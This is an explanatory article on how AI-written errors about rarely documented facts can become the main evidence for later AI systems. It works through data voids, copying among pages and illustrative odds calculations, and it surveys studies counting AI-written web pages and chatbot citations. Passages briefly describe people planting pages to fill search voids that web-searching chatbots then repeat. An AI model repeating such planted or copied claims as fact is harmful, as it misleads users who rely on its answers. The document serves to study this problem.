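# AI-written errors about rarely documented facts, and when they could become the main evidence

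## How an AI error can become a source, and which facts are thinly documented

Language models are programs that write answers, articles and other text after training on very large collections of writing. Since late 2022, people have used them to write a growing share of the public web. AI systems also draw on the web, both when they look something up and when developers train new models. An AI-written page is a public web page whose text came wholly or mostly from a language model, whether or not a person checked it. Some of these pages contain false statements, and a false statement becomes a recirculated error if another AI system uses it as a source or as training text.

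On most subjects, many human-written pages compete with an error of this kind. Thousands of them give the year of the first moon landing, but the opening date of a village footbridge may appear on only two, or none. The footbridge date is a thinly sourced fact, meaning that few or no independent human-written sources state it. Sources are independent when each author found the fact separately, without copying it from another source in the count. Researchers disagree about how often AI-written pages become the main evidence for such facts and how often later systems repeat those pages' mistakes.

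### The loop, step by step

Suppose a footbridge opened in 1911 and the only record of the date is in a county archive. Someone asks a chatbot when the bridge opened, and it wrongly answers 1923.

Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) explain where such an answer comes from in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a survey of research on rare facts. In training, a model repeatedly predicts the next word of a text, and each prediction leads to a small adjustment of its internal numbers. The expected adjustment from a fact is proportional to how often the fact appears, so a date that appears once in an enormous collection has almost no effect. The model often does better in training by predicting something typical. The survey's example is a person born in eighteenth-century France, for whom "peasant" is a safer prediction than any particular identity. The year 1923 is the same sort of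 guess, since it is plausible for a small bridge. Models frequently write such guesses as fluently as true statements.

The person who asked runs a walking website and puts the date on it. Nobody here means to deceive, which is why Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, treats AI errors as a distinct form of misinformation. A search engine then indexes the page, or a crawler (a program that collects web pages automatically) copies it into a collection of training text. A second AI system reads the page or trains on it and gives 1923 to a second writer, who publishes it too. Anyone who searches for the bridge then finds two pages with the same date. Both dates come from one guess, but neither page shows its provenance, meaning who first made the statement and on what basis.

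False claims could become their own sources before language models existed. *Can we cite Wikipedia?* (2025) describes fabrications, which a writer named Dalby had documented by 2009, that passed from Wikipedia into mainstream media and then returned to Wikipedia with that coverage as their "verified" source. A similar problem now occurs in scholarship. When later papers repeat a nonexistent reference, it appears to have a citation history and becomes harder to remove, according to *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026).

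Liu (2026), in *When Generated Information Returns*, ran a small version of the loop under controlled conditions. Over five rounds, four language models wrote short articles about twelve facts, each time from a packet in which six items gave a false account and two gave the correct one. From the third round, Liu split the process into two branches. In one, the models' own articles from the previous round went back into the packet; in the other, outside material took the same places. By the last round, the complete false claim appeared in 92 of 96 articles in the first branch and 85 of 96 in the second. Yet only 14 articles in the first branch endorsed the claim, compared with 22 in the second. The models tended to turn flat assertions into reports of what other people were saying, which repeated the false detail in more cautious wording.

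The effect is modest and uneven. One model, Kimi-K2.6, accounts for six of the seven extra articles, and the packet already contained so many errors that there was little room for a further rise. Language models also did the labelling, though a second labeller found effects in the same directions, with lower counts. Liu then removed the false detail from some of the recycled articles and had two of the models write again. Across the twelve facts, the error reappeared about as often as before because the rest of the packet still contained it. For the footbridge, this suggests that correcting the walking website may achieve little once other pages repeat the wrong date.

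### Retrieval and training

A published error can reach another AI system by two routes, and they run at very different speeds.

An error can reach a chatbot's answers within hours or days through retrieval, the step in which a system searches for documents and reads them before it answers. Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, put new pages on a website more than six years old, and search engines had indexed them within two days. OpenAI's search results can take about 24 hours to reflect a change in a site's robots.txt, the file that sets out what crawlers may collect, according to the company's crawler documentation. A single page can be enough, because the system may find nothing else on the question. A careful person who saw only two blogs and a forum in a page of search results might find that odd and stop there. Guerra and colleagues point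 out that such warning signs disappear when a chatbot turns the same material into a finished paragraph.

Training is a slower route. A page published today cannot affect parametric knowledge, meaning what a model can state without searching, until a developer has collected new text, trained a model on it and released the result, which takes months or longer. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the public web as the largest source of training text and estimates that about 24% of crawlable pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026.

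A date that appears on only one page has little effect on a model in training, which is also why the first model had to guess. An error probably has to be copied many times before a model learns it. If the walking website later corrects its date, a search system can find the correction after the next crawl, but a model that learned the old date keeps it until it is trained again and can state it without a link for readers to check. Shao also mentions model collapse, a possible general decline in models trained on text from earlier models. A single false date could survive without any such decline.

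The two routes can begin with the same visit. OpenAI runs one crawler for search and another for training, and a site owner can allow one and block the other. If the owner allows both, OpenAI may use a single crawl for both purposes.

### Three kinds of thinly sourced fact

Most subjects belong to the long tail, meaning that people rarely write about them. Badhe and colleagues describe the distribution of facts in web text as a steep power law, in which a small fraction of facts appears very often and the majority hardly at all. They add that the field has no agreed definition of long-tail knowledge, and that low frequency alone does not capture it. Whether an AI error can become a source for a fact depends on why the fact is thinly documented and how long it stays that way.

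Obscure entities are people, places, firms and works that few people have any reason to write about, like the footbridge. They may stay thinly sourced forever because no reporter is about to cover them. In regions that digitised their historical records late or patchily, even events that once mattered locally can have almost no online record. If a wrong date fills such a gap, nothing will ordinarily replace it.

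Niche technical details differ because a correct source often exists. The procedural rules of a lower court are written down somewhere, as are the settings of an old industrial controller. Searches miss these documents because they use different words from the question, are scans, or sit behind a login. Badhe and colleagues report that models that do well on standardised bar exam questions frequently invent answers about local statutes and the rules of lower courts. An AI-written page that repeats the user's question in its title may well be easier to find than the rulebook. The correct information is scarce only in search results, and anyone who has the rulebook can settle the question at once.

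Recent events are thinly documented only until more reports are published. They happen after a model's training text ends, so a system has to rely on retrieval to describe them. Interest tends to peak in the first hours, when the fewest people have established what happened. Accurate reports later outnumber the early guesses, although the early pages may stay online.

How well a fact is documented also depends on the language. An event with hundreds of sources in English may have three in Gaelic. *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025), by an editor at NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, refers to tests in which chatbots were especially prone to cite a Kremlin-linked network of websites when the questions came in Gaelic, Finnish, Swedish, Danish or Norwegian. Reliable material on the same topics was sparse in those languages.

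### Data voids

The idea that a scarcity of sources is a weakness comes from the study of search engines, several years before chatbots could search. In 2016 Michael Golebiewski, a project manager at Microsoft's search engine Bing, and the researcher danah boyd noticed people in online forums discussing how to capture the results for search terms that hardly anyone else used. Golebiewski used the term "data void" for a search query on which little or no reliable material exists, so that whatever someone publishes fills the results.

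*Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) places these queries between two extremes: a search for "basketball", which returns a practically endless supply of pages, and a search for a random string of letters, which returns nothing. The long tail of queries between them returns a little material, some of it bad. In Data & Society's *Making Sense of Data Voids*, boyd recalls that search engines of that period never indicated that there was too little information; their designers had built them to return "something, anything". Users went to the second page of results for fewer than 3% of Bing queries.

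Golebiewski and boyd used Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas community of roughly 500 people, as one of their examples. Bing and Google both reported tens of thousands of results for it, but most of the first page came from services such as AccuWeather and City-Data, which automatically generate a page for every town in the country. Golebiewski and boyd judged that anyone with some new content and a little search optimisation could get their own page among these results.

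Sutherland Springs, also in Texas, is an example of a short-lived void. Few people had searched for the town before a gunman attacked a church there in November 2017. Within hours, Twitter and Reddit users had tied the town and the gunman's name to Antifa, a label for militant left-wing activists, and the false link reached the front page of search results. Newsweek then ran a headline that attributed the claim to far-right media, but search pages cut off the attribution and showed only the claim. The expanded 2019 edition of *Data voids* lists five types of void and observes that legitimate news eventually fills those around breaking events. Voids around outdated terms fill slowly.

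Golebiewski and boyd were mostly concerned with people who exploit voids on purpose, but an error can recirculate without anyone intending it if a page containing the error happens to fill a gap. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov and colleagues (2025) apply the concept to chatbots that search the web and stress that voids "do not inherently produce disinformation". Scarcity makes a system more likely to use a bad page, but somebody or something still has to produce that page.

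Some voids concern people or events that never existed, so there are no true facts about them to find. After a Russian strike on the Ukrainian city of Kryvyi Rih in January 2025, Russian state media reported the death of a Danish F-16 pilot named Jepp Hansen. The Danish military said it had no such instructor. Because the pilot did not exist, nobody had written about him, and at first no page contradicted the story. Sadeghi reports that several chatbots repeated it as fact. People invented this story, but one invented by a model would also have had no page contradicting it at first.

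### Being the main evidence, and being wrong

The argument for treating recirculated AI falsehoods as a minor problem is that human sources far outnumber them. Even Sadeghi, who is not optimistic about chatbots, grants that they tend to be reliable on heavily covered events such as the Bucha massacre. According to Alyukov and colleagues, a falsehood reaches a user only when the question is highly specific, the topic is poorly covered, and the chatbot's safeguards fail, and even then most chatbots treat the claim critically.

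The counterargument is that accurate pages only help on the topics they cover, so a million pages about basketball don't help with a question about the footbridge. On subjects with little coverage, Sadeghi argues, even a handful of unreliable sources can shape the answer. Someone who asks about their own village, or about an accident that happened this morning, already meets the first two of those conditions. The third may be weaker protection than it looks, because Alyukov and colleagues tested political propaganda, which developers have good reason to guard against, and a wrong year for a bridge is unlikely to trigger any safeguard. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on how many questions to AI systems are about rarely documented subjects, and what the systems find when they search for answers.

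AI-written pages can be the main evidence on a fact without being wrong about it. Automatically generated pages dominated the search results for Harrold-Oklaunion in 2018, but Golebiewski and boyd did not report that any of them were false. A model may produce the only page on a subject by correctly summarising a county record. An AI-written page that is wrong may also do no harm if there are fifty accurate pages on the same subject.

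The two claims also need different evidence, and dominance is much easier to measure than accuracy. A count of AI-written pages, such as the one by Visokay and colleagues, measures how text was produced, and theirs includes pages that a person wrote and a model only edited. To check whether the pages are right, a researcher needs an independent source, which for a thinly documented fact may mean visiting an archive.

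Dominance is a problem even when the pages are accurate, because ten faithful rewrites of one source provide no more independent confirmation than the source alone. If the source is wrong, all ten repeat the error. Liu proposes that retrieval systems track which pages derive from which, so that several rewrites of one account are not counted as independent sources.

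## A simple model of when copied errors outweigh human sources

Suppose two local historians have each looked up the footbridge in the county archive and published the correct date, 1911, while eight AI-written pages have the wrong date, 1923. Which date a reader of all ten pages believes depends on the numbers of human-written and AI-written pages, the error rate of each kind, how much the AI-written pages copy one another, and how much weight the reader gives each page. The reader may be a person or an AI system that has searched the web.

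A short calculation shows how these quantities work together. It is only an illustration, with round numbers that nobody has measured for real footbridges.

### Ten pages and three readers

Suppose the reader has narrowed the date down to 1911 or 1923 and starts with no preference. A page that is right 80% of the time is four times as likely to give the true date as the false one, so finding 1923 on it should multiply the reader's odds on 1923 by four. In general, a page that is right with probability A multiplies the odds on the date it gives by A/(1 − A). If the pages err independently, the reader multiplies these factors together. *Data Fusion* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2015) uses a more general version of this rule to choose between websites that disagree.

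In this model, each human-written page is right 95% of the time and each AI-written page 60% of the time. A reader who knows nothing about the pages might treat all ten as 80% reliable, so each page would multiply the odds for its date by four. With two pages giving 1911 and eight giving 1923, the odds are 4⁶, or about 4,100 to 1, for 1923, the wrong date. If the reader assumes the same reliability above 50% for every page, the date given by more pages always comes out ahead, and a higher figure only makes the reader more certain of it.

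A reader does much better if they know how reliable each page is. Each human-written page has a factor of 0.95/0.05, or 19, and the two multiply to 361. Each AI-written page has a factor of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and the eight multiply to 25.6. The odds for the true date, 1911, are then 361 to 25.6, or about 14 to 1. If the reader also knows that the eight pages are copies of one page, the factor of 1.5 counts only once, and the odds rise to about 240 to 1.

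Without the second historian's page, a reader who knows how reliable each source is but not that some pages are copies switches to favouring 1923, by 25.6 to 19. With no human-written page, all three readers favour 1923, although the one who discounts the copies does so by only 3 to 2.

The same eight errors are harmless on a well-covered subject. If 200 human-written pages had the true date, even the reader who treats every page as 80% reliable would favour that date by 4¹⁹² to 1, a number with 116 digits. That figure is too high, because 200 pages about one event are never fully independent. Even if they counted as only 20 independent pages, though, the odds would be about 17 million to 1. To outweigh all 200, more than 200 AI-written pages would have to repeat the error.

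A system that reads only a few pages has similar protection. The exposure share is the AI-written fraction of the documents retrieved for a question. For the footbridge, it is 80% if the system reads all ten pages. For the well-covered subject, it would be about 4% if the system picked pages at random, though search systems do not pick at random.

### Copies and coincidences

Undetected copying is much more damaging when a question has more than one possible wrong answer, as a question about a date does. In Dong and colleagues' general rule, a page's factor is nA/(1 − A), where n is the number of possible wrong answers. The factor grows with n because independent mistakes would scatter across those answers, which makes agreement between pages stronger evidence that they are right.

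With nine plausible wrong years, the factor for an AI-written page rises from 1.5 to 13.5 and the factor for a human-written page from 19 to 171. A reader who knows the reliabilities but believes the pages are independent favours 1923 by about 38,000 to 1. A reader who knows that the eight pages are copies favours 1911 by about 2,200 to 1. The first reader would choose the false date even if there were only two plausible wrong years.

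The misled reader calculated correctly but misjudged where the pages came from. Eight pages that are each wrong 40% of the time would all be wrong only about once in 1,500 cases if they were independent, but in 40% of cases if they were copies of one page. Copying therefore makes unanimous errors far more common, and they look just like the agreement a careful reader would normally trust.

Dong and colleagues tested several ways of weighing sources on author lists from 877 online bookshops, checking the results for 100 books against the covers. Taking the most common list gave the right authors for 71% of them. Weighting each shop by its estimated accuracy alone gave 79%, allowing for copying alone gave 83%, and doing both gave 87%. The shops that others copied most were not especially trustworthy, since a simple vote among ten of them was right only 58% of the time.

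Their method looks for shared mistakes, because two independent shops will often have the same correct list but will rarely make the same error. It would be hard to apply to the footbridge because two pages about a bridge may share only a single date, whereas Dong and colleagues looked for copying between shops with at least ten books in common. The method also needs some idea of which answers are false. If a source has many copies, their shared errors can win the first round of voting and be treated as correct, which makes the copying hard to detect. *Data Fusion* therefore includes copying in the calculation from the start. Even then, *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) points out that looking for shared mistakes does not work when sites copy a good source.

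### Why errors are likelier where sources are scarce

The calculation fixes the reliability of AI-written pages at 60%, but language models tend to do worst where text is scarce. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gives a statistical reason, which applies to arbitrary facts that a model cannot work out from a rule, such as what someone ate for lunch. A calibrated model generates pieces of information about as often as they occur in ordinary text. Ordinary text keeps supplying facts that were absent from the training text, so the model must also produce some statements it has not seen. Most of these will be false, because the model has no way to separate the true ones from the far more numerous false possibilities. The share of observations that occur exactly once approximates the chance that the next observation will be new. If 20 of a birdwatcher's 100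 sightings are of species that appear only once in the notebook, about a fifth of later sightings should be of new species. The rate of false statements is then at least the share of facts seen once, minus the model's miscalibration and two terms that are usually small. According to *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), if 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training text, a model that has had no further training should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

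Experiments broadly support the link. In the controlled simulations of *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), false statements rose roughly in line with the share of facts seen once. *CommonWhy* (2026) varied how well known the subjects of its questions were while keeping the reasoning the same, and every model did worse on the obscure subjects. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) found that prominence helped models much more with names than with founding dates, which suggests that even for a famous subject, each fact needs enough mentions of its own.

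The assumed 60% is plausible for some kinds of obscure fact. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) tested ten models on academic references and found that the share of references each model made up ranged from 11.4% to 56.8%. References are a harsh test, though, and the error rate depends heavily on which model wrote the page.

### Different models, same mistakes

AI-written pages might repeat an error without copying one another, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, while random choice would have produced 33%. More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even when the models came from different companies.

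Later studies found the same pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences were logically related. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected if their errors had been independent.

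A standard formula converts this overlap into an equivalent number of independent sources. It counts n sources with an average error correlation of ρ (0 if independent, 1 if identical) as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured a correlation of 0.56 between GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 when each judged which of two responses was better. At that correlation, eight AI-written pages from different models would count as about 1.6 independent pages, and even an unlimited number would count as fewer than two. The figure is only a rough guide for the footbridge, since judging responses differs from recalling a date. Hossain and colleagues also warn that the formula summarises lost information and does not predict how often a majority will be right.

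Multiple-choice tests probably overstate how often models would agree on a wrong date, because they give every model the same short list of mistakes to choose from. When Kalai and colleagues asked one model three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, it gave three different wrong dates. Three chatbots invented three different titles for his dissertation. Models' agreement on invented software names falls between these cases. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026), a study of code in the programming language Rust, found that more than one model produced 55% of the nonexistent module names but only 25% of the other invented items. If eight pages gave the same wrong year for a bridge, copying would therefore be a more likely explanation than coincidence.

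Agreement between models can be good evidence on other kinds of question. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) tested ways of choosing among candidate answers on seven benchmarks, several of them in mathematics. Among the methods that were not given the solution, choosing the answer that different models agreed on worked best on every benchmark. A model can catch a mistake in mathematics by working through the problem again, but it cannot work out when a bridge was built by reasoning alone.

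### A recent event over time

For a recent event, the number of human-written pages changes quickly. The table below follows an imaginary event with one true and one false account, using the same reliabilities as before. All the human-written pages give the true account, and all the AI-written pages are copies of one page that gives the false account.

| Time | Human-written pages | AI-written pages | Reader who treats every page as 80% reliable | Reader who knows the reliabilities and the copying |
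|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hours | 0 | 3 | 64 to 1 for the false account | 1.5 to 1 for the false account |
| End of first day | 2 | 8 | About 4,100 to 1 for the false account | About 240 to 1 for the true account |
| End of first week | 20 | 12 | About 65,500 to 1 for the true account | More than 10²⁵ to 1 for the true account |

In this example, reporters solve the problem within a week. The footbridge stays in the second row, and its position gets worse if more AI-written pages appear.

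The recovery is less certain if AI systems keep writing pages and copy whichever account has more pages at the time. The true account then catches up only if people publish accurate pages faster than AI systems publish false copies. At the end of the first day, the false account leads by six pages. If people then publish ten accurate pages a day and AI systems publish four copies, the gap closes in one day, after which new AI-written pages start to repeat the true account. If people publish four and AI systems publish ten, the false account's lead grows by six pages a day.

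This version is pessimistic because it leaves out readers' ability to check publication dates and the outlet's reputation, but it is optimistic about early human reports, which are often wrong too.

### Reasons the error may not spread

The example assumes that someone publishes eight AI-written pages about a footbridge. Hardly anyone searches for the bridge, so people who publish for advertising money have little reason to write about it. If no AI-written pages exist, the answer depends on the two historians. But a small audience does little to deter publishers when pages cost almost nothing to make, as the automatically generated pages about Harrold-Oklaunion showed before language models were in common use. Fewer than eight pages can also be enough. If there is only one human-written page, two wrong AI-written pages will mislead a reader who counts pages.

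AI-written pages may also be much more accurate than 60% because many of them paraphrase a human-written page. If the original is right 95% of the time and the paraphrase preserves its date 95% of the time, the new page is right about 90% of the time. Most of the eight pages would then give 1911. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason why a model must make things up when it rewrites a text it has been given, since the result can be checked against the source. Models still sometimes add false details, however. Paraphrasing also helps only if the model finds a correct page. Search components do worse on rare names, according to *With Argus Eyes* (2026), and if the date is only in the archive, there is nothing online to find.

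A system can also decline to answer. Kalai and Vempala's lower limit applies to calibrated models, and further training can reduce errors at some cost in calibration. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) tested three models whose false-answer rates started at 30–50%. An instruction to abstain when unsure cut the rate to zero for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, but both also refused 10% of the questions they could have answered. If the first chatbot had declined to guess the footbridge's date, the walking website would have had nothing to copy.

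Badhe and colleagues report that training on human feedback can teach models to hedge or abstain on obscure questions, but Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmarks encourage developers to build models that guess. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", so a model that guesses scores at least as well as one that admits uncertainty. They propose telling models how confident they should be before answering, and setting the penalty for wrong answers accordingly. At a threshold of 90%, for example, a model would lose nine points for a wrong answer and gain one for a right answer.

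A threshold like this works only if the system's confidence accounts for copying. The reader who treats all ten footbridge pages as 80% reliable is more than 99.9% confident that the answer is 1923, and would give it. A reader who finds only the eight AI-written pages and knows they are copies is 60% confident, and would decline to answer.

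## Counts of AI-written pages on thinly covered subjects

The footbridge example used a hypothetical mix of eight AI-written pages and two human-written ones. That mix is realistic only if AI-written pages are common on subjects that few people write about. Several teams have counted AI-written pages across the web, and some have compared well-known sites with obscure ones.

### Estimates for the whole web

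Counts of AI-written content online are much lower than a 2022 report by Europol, the European Union's police agency, projected. The report estimated that AI would generate 90% of online content by 2026, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025).

Graphite, a search-marketing firm, estimates in *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* (May 2026) that AI writes about half of new English-language articles. Its researchers ran detection software on 55,400 articles from Common Crawl, a public archive built from regular scans of the web, and counted an article as AI-written if the software attributed most of its text to AI. The share reached 35.9% within a year of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, has stayed near 50% since early 2025, and was 49.9% in the first quarter of 2026.

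Half of new articles amounts to much less than half of the web, because old pages stay online and many pages are not articles. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* reports significant signs of AI authorship in 10% of English-language pages collected in July 2026, but in over a third of those published after ChatGPT's release. The 24% estimate by Visokay and colleagues covers all languages. *DeGenTWeb* (He, Ardi and colleagues, 2026) counted whole sites and found that language models had written most or all of the informational text on 20.9% of them, up from 2.0% in late 2022.

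| Study | What it counted | AI share |
|---|---|---|
| Graphite | New English-language articles, first quarter of 2026 | 49.9% |
| Pew Research Center | English-language pages of any age, July 2026 | 10% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages of any age in any language, August 2026 | About 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English-only pages of any age, August 2026 | 32.8% |
| He and colleagues | Sites with at least 15 suitable English pages, January to July 2026 | 20.9% |

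Graphite's estimate of the AI-written share has levelled off, while Visokay and colleagues found that growth accelerated from 4.6 percentage points a year in 2023 and 2024 to 8.1 since. These findings can both be true, because if half of new pages are AI-written, the share for the whole web will keep rising towards half as new pages accumulate.

Pew's 10% is harder to reconcile with the 32.8% that Visokay and colleagues estimate for English pages, because both teams sampled Common Crawl in the summer of 2026 and used the same detector, Open Pangram.

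### Detector errors

A detector uses style to infer whether a person or an AI wrote a text. Open Pangram's developers trained it on examples labelled as human-written, AI-edited or AI-generated, and it looks for patterns that distinguish them. Binoculars, which He and colleagues used, needs no labelled examples. It uses a pair of language models to measure how predictable the wording is, since models tend to write more predictably than people do. It can wrongly flag human writing that is common in language models' training data, as when He and colleagues' system flagged a site that hosts the Bible.

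A stricter threshold wrongly flags fewer human-written texts but misses more AI-written ones. On one benchmark, lowering the false-positive rate of the detector Binoculars from 5% to 1% raised the share of AI-written texts it missed from 20% to 27%. False positives distort counts most where AI text is rare. As He and colleagues calculate, if 5% of sites were mostly AI-written, a detector that wrongly flagged 1% of the others would be wrong about roughly one in six of the sites it flagged.

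They reduced this problem by judging 15 pages from each site together, which cut false positives to 0.12% of human-written sites in their tests. However, they could not classify any site with fewer than 15 suitable pages. Only about 117,000 of the 1.3 million sites they sampled had enough, so a website about walking with only a few posts would not appear in their count.

A researcher who knows a detector's error rates can correct for them. If the detector flags a share F of all pages, wrongly flags a share P of human-written pages and catches a share S of AI-written ones, the true AI share is (F − P)/(S − P). Suppose it flags 7% of all pages and 1% of human-written ones. The true AI share is then 8.5% if the detector catches 72% of AI-written pages, but 17% if it catches only 36%.

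Brooks and colleagues, who studied Wikipedia articles in 2024, subtracted an estimated false-positive rate and treated the remainder as a lower bound. Visokay and colleagues used a statistical model that corrects for both false positives and missed pages. They estimated false positives from pages that Common Crawl collected before 2022, when language models had written very little of the web, and missed pages from labelled test collections.

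This correction explains only a small part of the gap between Pew and Visokay and colleagues. In the test collections, Open Pangram caught about 73% of fully AI-generated English text. Adjusting for that rate and a 1% false-positive rate raises Pew's 10% to about 13%. The detector flagged about 1% of .com pages in Pew's samples from 2021, compared with 4.5% of English-only pages in the pre-2022 samples of Visokay and colleagues. This difference suggests the two teams used different settings or different kinds of text. For instance, Visokay and colleagues left out pages with fewer than 500 characters. Both teams found a clear rise, but the current AI share of English pages is uncertain by a factor of two or three.

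The share of AI-written text that detectors miss is especially hard to establish. Graphite tested its three detectors on articles it had generated with recent models, and on average each missed less than 2%. For *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) also generated 200 test texts, and two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, caught them all. The researchers then tested both detectors on 105 articles from seven websites that journalists had identified as AI-generated. If AI wrote all of these articles, each detector missed about 30% of them.

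One possible reason is that publishers revise a model's drafts, and Graphite did not test its detectors on revised drafts. If the detectors missed 31% of AI-written articles, AI's true share of new articles would be just over 70% instead of 50%. Revision also makes the categories less clear. People use AI to outline, draft, rewrite and edit, as Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) points out, so many articles are partly human and partly AI work.

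### Prominent and obscure sites

Visokay and colleagues come closest to counting AI-written pages by obscurity. They ranked web domains by PageRank, which scores a domain by the number and importance of the other domains that link to it. In August 2026, 11.6% of pages on the highest-ranked domains contained AI-generated or AI-edited text, compared with 27.5% on the lowest-ranked. The highest-ranked group is a few hundred domains, such as WordPress.org, Wikimedia and the Internet Archive. The lowest-ranked group contains 90% of all domains, including small businesses, local organisations and personal sites.

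The share rose steadily from the most-linked group to the least-linked. This pattern barely changed when the researchers adjusted for language, page length and domain ending, so those factors explain little of it. The least-linked 99% of domains, which hold about 70% of pages, accounted for 79% of the growth in AI text since December 2021.

These results support the idea that AI text is most common where few people look, but nearly three-quarters of pages on even the least-linked domains appear to contain none. The ranking measures the obscurity of sites rather than subjects. An AI-written post about the moon landing on a dog walker's website counts towards the least-linked group, and a Wikipedia article about a hamlet counts towards the most-linked.

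Local newspapers, whose subjects are more likely to be thinly sourced, show a similar pattern. Russell and colleagues examined 186,000 articles that 1,500 American newspapers published in the summer of 2025. They detected AI use in roughly 9%, mostly at small local outlets, according to Visokay and colleagues. A local paper may send the only reporter to a council meeting, so its article may be the only public account. A detector may flag both an article that a model wrote from the reporter's notes and one that a model rewrote from a press release. The first is still an independent source, although the model may have added a mistake, while the second adds no independent evidence.

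Readers usually can't tell from the page either. Allaham and Diakopoulos looked for disclosures of AI use on 200 web pages that Pangram had flagged, and found none.

Official sites contain much less AI text than .com sites. Visokay and colleagues estimate 5.8% for .gov pages and 6.1% for .edu pages, compared with 29.5% for .com. Pew's figures are lower, at around 1% for .gov and .edu and roughly 10% for .com. A rule or technical standard that a public body has put online is therefore likely to be written by a person. But people and search systems may still fail to find it, as happens with obscure documents from lower courts.

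The results by language show the opposite pattern. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 17.0% of pages without English contain AI text, about half the English-only share. This is weak evidence against the idea that AI text is more common in languages with fewer writers. Open Pangram caught only 36% of AI text in the non-English test collection. The statistical model corrects for this, but it applies one detection rate to all non-English languages, and more than half of the non-English pages were in languages that none of the test collections covered. The non-English average also combines small languages with large ones such as Spanish and Japanese, so it doesn't show how common AI text is in Gaelic.

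Websites were publishing machine translations long before ChatGPT, but Visokay and colleagues treat text from before 2022 as almost entirely free of AI. Their estimates therefore cannot show how much of the web in a small language is machine-translated, or how many of those translations contain errors.

### Why small numbers matter

AI-written pages would be the main evidence more often on thinly covered subjects, even if pages on every subject were equally likely to be AI-written. If each page independently had a 27.5% chance of being AI-written, a subject with one page would have a 27.5% chance of depending entirely on an AI-written page. On a subject with ten pages, AI-written pages would be in the majority only about 3% of the time.

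On this assumption, only about one subject in 1,200 would have eight or more AI-written pages out of ten, as in the footbridge example. The example is more realistic if the pages have a common origin, since one publisher can generate many pages about the same bridge. He et al. found that many mostly AI-written sites share an owner, and that these sites sell goods and services more often than other sites do. That makes bulk publishing more plausible for holiday destinations and kitchen appliances than for footbridges.

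The 27.5% is also too high for this purpose in one respect, because it includes pages that a person wrote and a model only edited. A local historian who asks a chatbot to correct a post's grammar is still an independent source for the date.

### AI-written pages among chatbots' references

An AI-written page can only mislead a chatbot that finds it, so the share of AI-written pages among those chatbots use may matter more than their share of the web. In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) collected the references ChatGPT gave when answering about 1,000 questions, as starting material for simulations of AI search. They classified 38.9% of the references as AI-written in January 2026 and 42.7% in June.

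The share depended heavily on the type of question. For questions that compare named products, places or people, such as a request for the best restaurants in San Francisco, it rose from 41.1% in January to 45.8% in June. For general advice, such as how to improve one's personal branding, it rose from 20.6% to 27.5%. Comparison questions raised the overall share because they made up more than four-fifths of the set. With equal numbers of references from both types, the overall share would have been about 31% in January and 37% in June.

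Druck and Smith work for Graphite, which advises companies on becoming more visible in AI search. Axios' *AI's brain is getting bloated with AI content* notes that their research has not been peer reviewed. They used a single detector, GPTZero, and counted a page as AI-written even if GPTZero labelled it "Mixed". In Graphite's count of new articles, GPTZero labelled 6.4% "Mixed". If "Mixed" pages were equally common among ChatGPT's references, excluding them would reduce the June figure to about 36%.

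The choice of questions is a bigger obstacle to applying these figures to thinly sourced facts. Druck and Smith excluded plain factual questions, which have one correct answer, because the simulations needed questions with varied answers. They would have excluded a question about when the footbridge opened. The high share on comparison questions probably has little to do with scarcity, because people have written a lot about restaurants in San Francisco and marketers have a strong incentive to publish pages that recommend their clients.

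Graphite also reported in a May 2026 study that AI-written articles "largely do not appear in Google and ChatGPT", and suggested that poor search performance explains why their share of new articles stopped growing. *Study Finds AI-Written Articles Now Roughly Equal Human Output Online*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news, gives figures from Graphite's 2025 research. People had written 86% of the top Google results and 82% of the articles that chatbots cited.

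The remaining 18% of chatbot citations went to AI-written pages, less than half the share Druck and Smith found for ChatGPT in January 2026. Part of the increase may be real, since their own figures rose within five months. But the earlier research used a different detector, Surfer, and may have used different questions, so the comparison doesn't establish a trend.

In an independent check, Allaham and Diakopoulos of Northwestern University put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They ran Pangram on the 19,154 cited pages whose text they could collect, and it classified about 16% as AI-generated. If Pangram missed 31% of AI-generated pages, as it did on the articles from the seven websites, the true share would be about 23%.

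AI-generated pages made up 27.8% of the sources Copilot cited, compared with 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT. The ChatGPT figure appears to be too low, because it is a share of all 10,453 pages ChatGPT cited, including those whose text the researchers could not collect. If they collected text from the same proportion of ChatGPT's pages as of the whole set, the AI-generated share of the collected pages would be about 10%.

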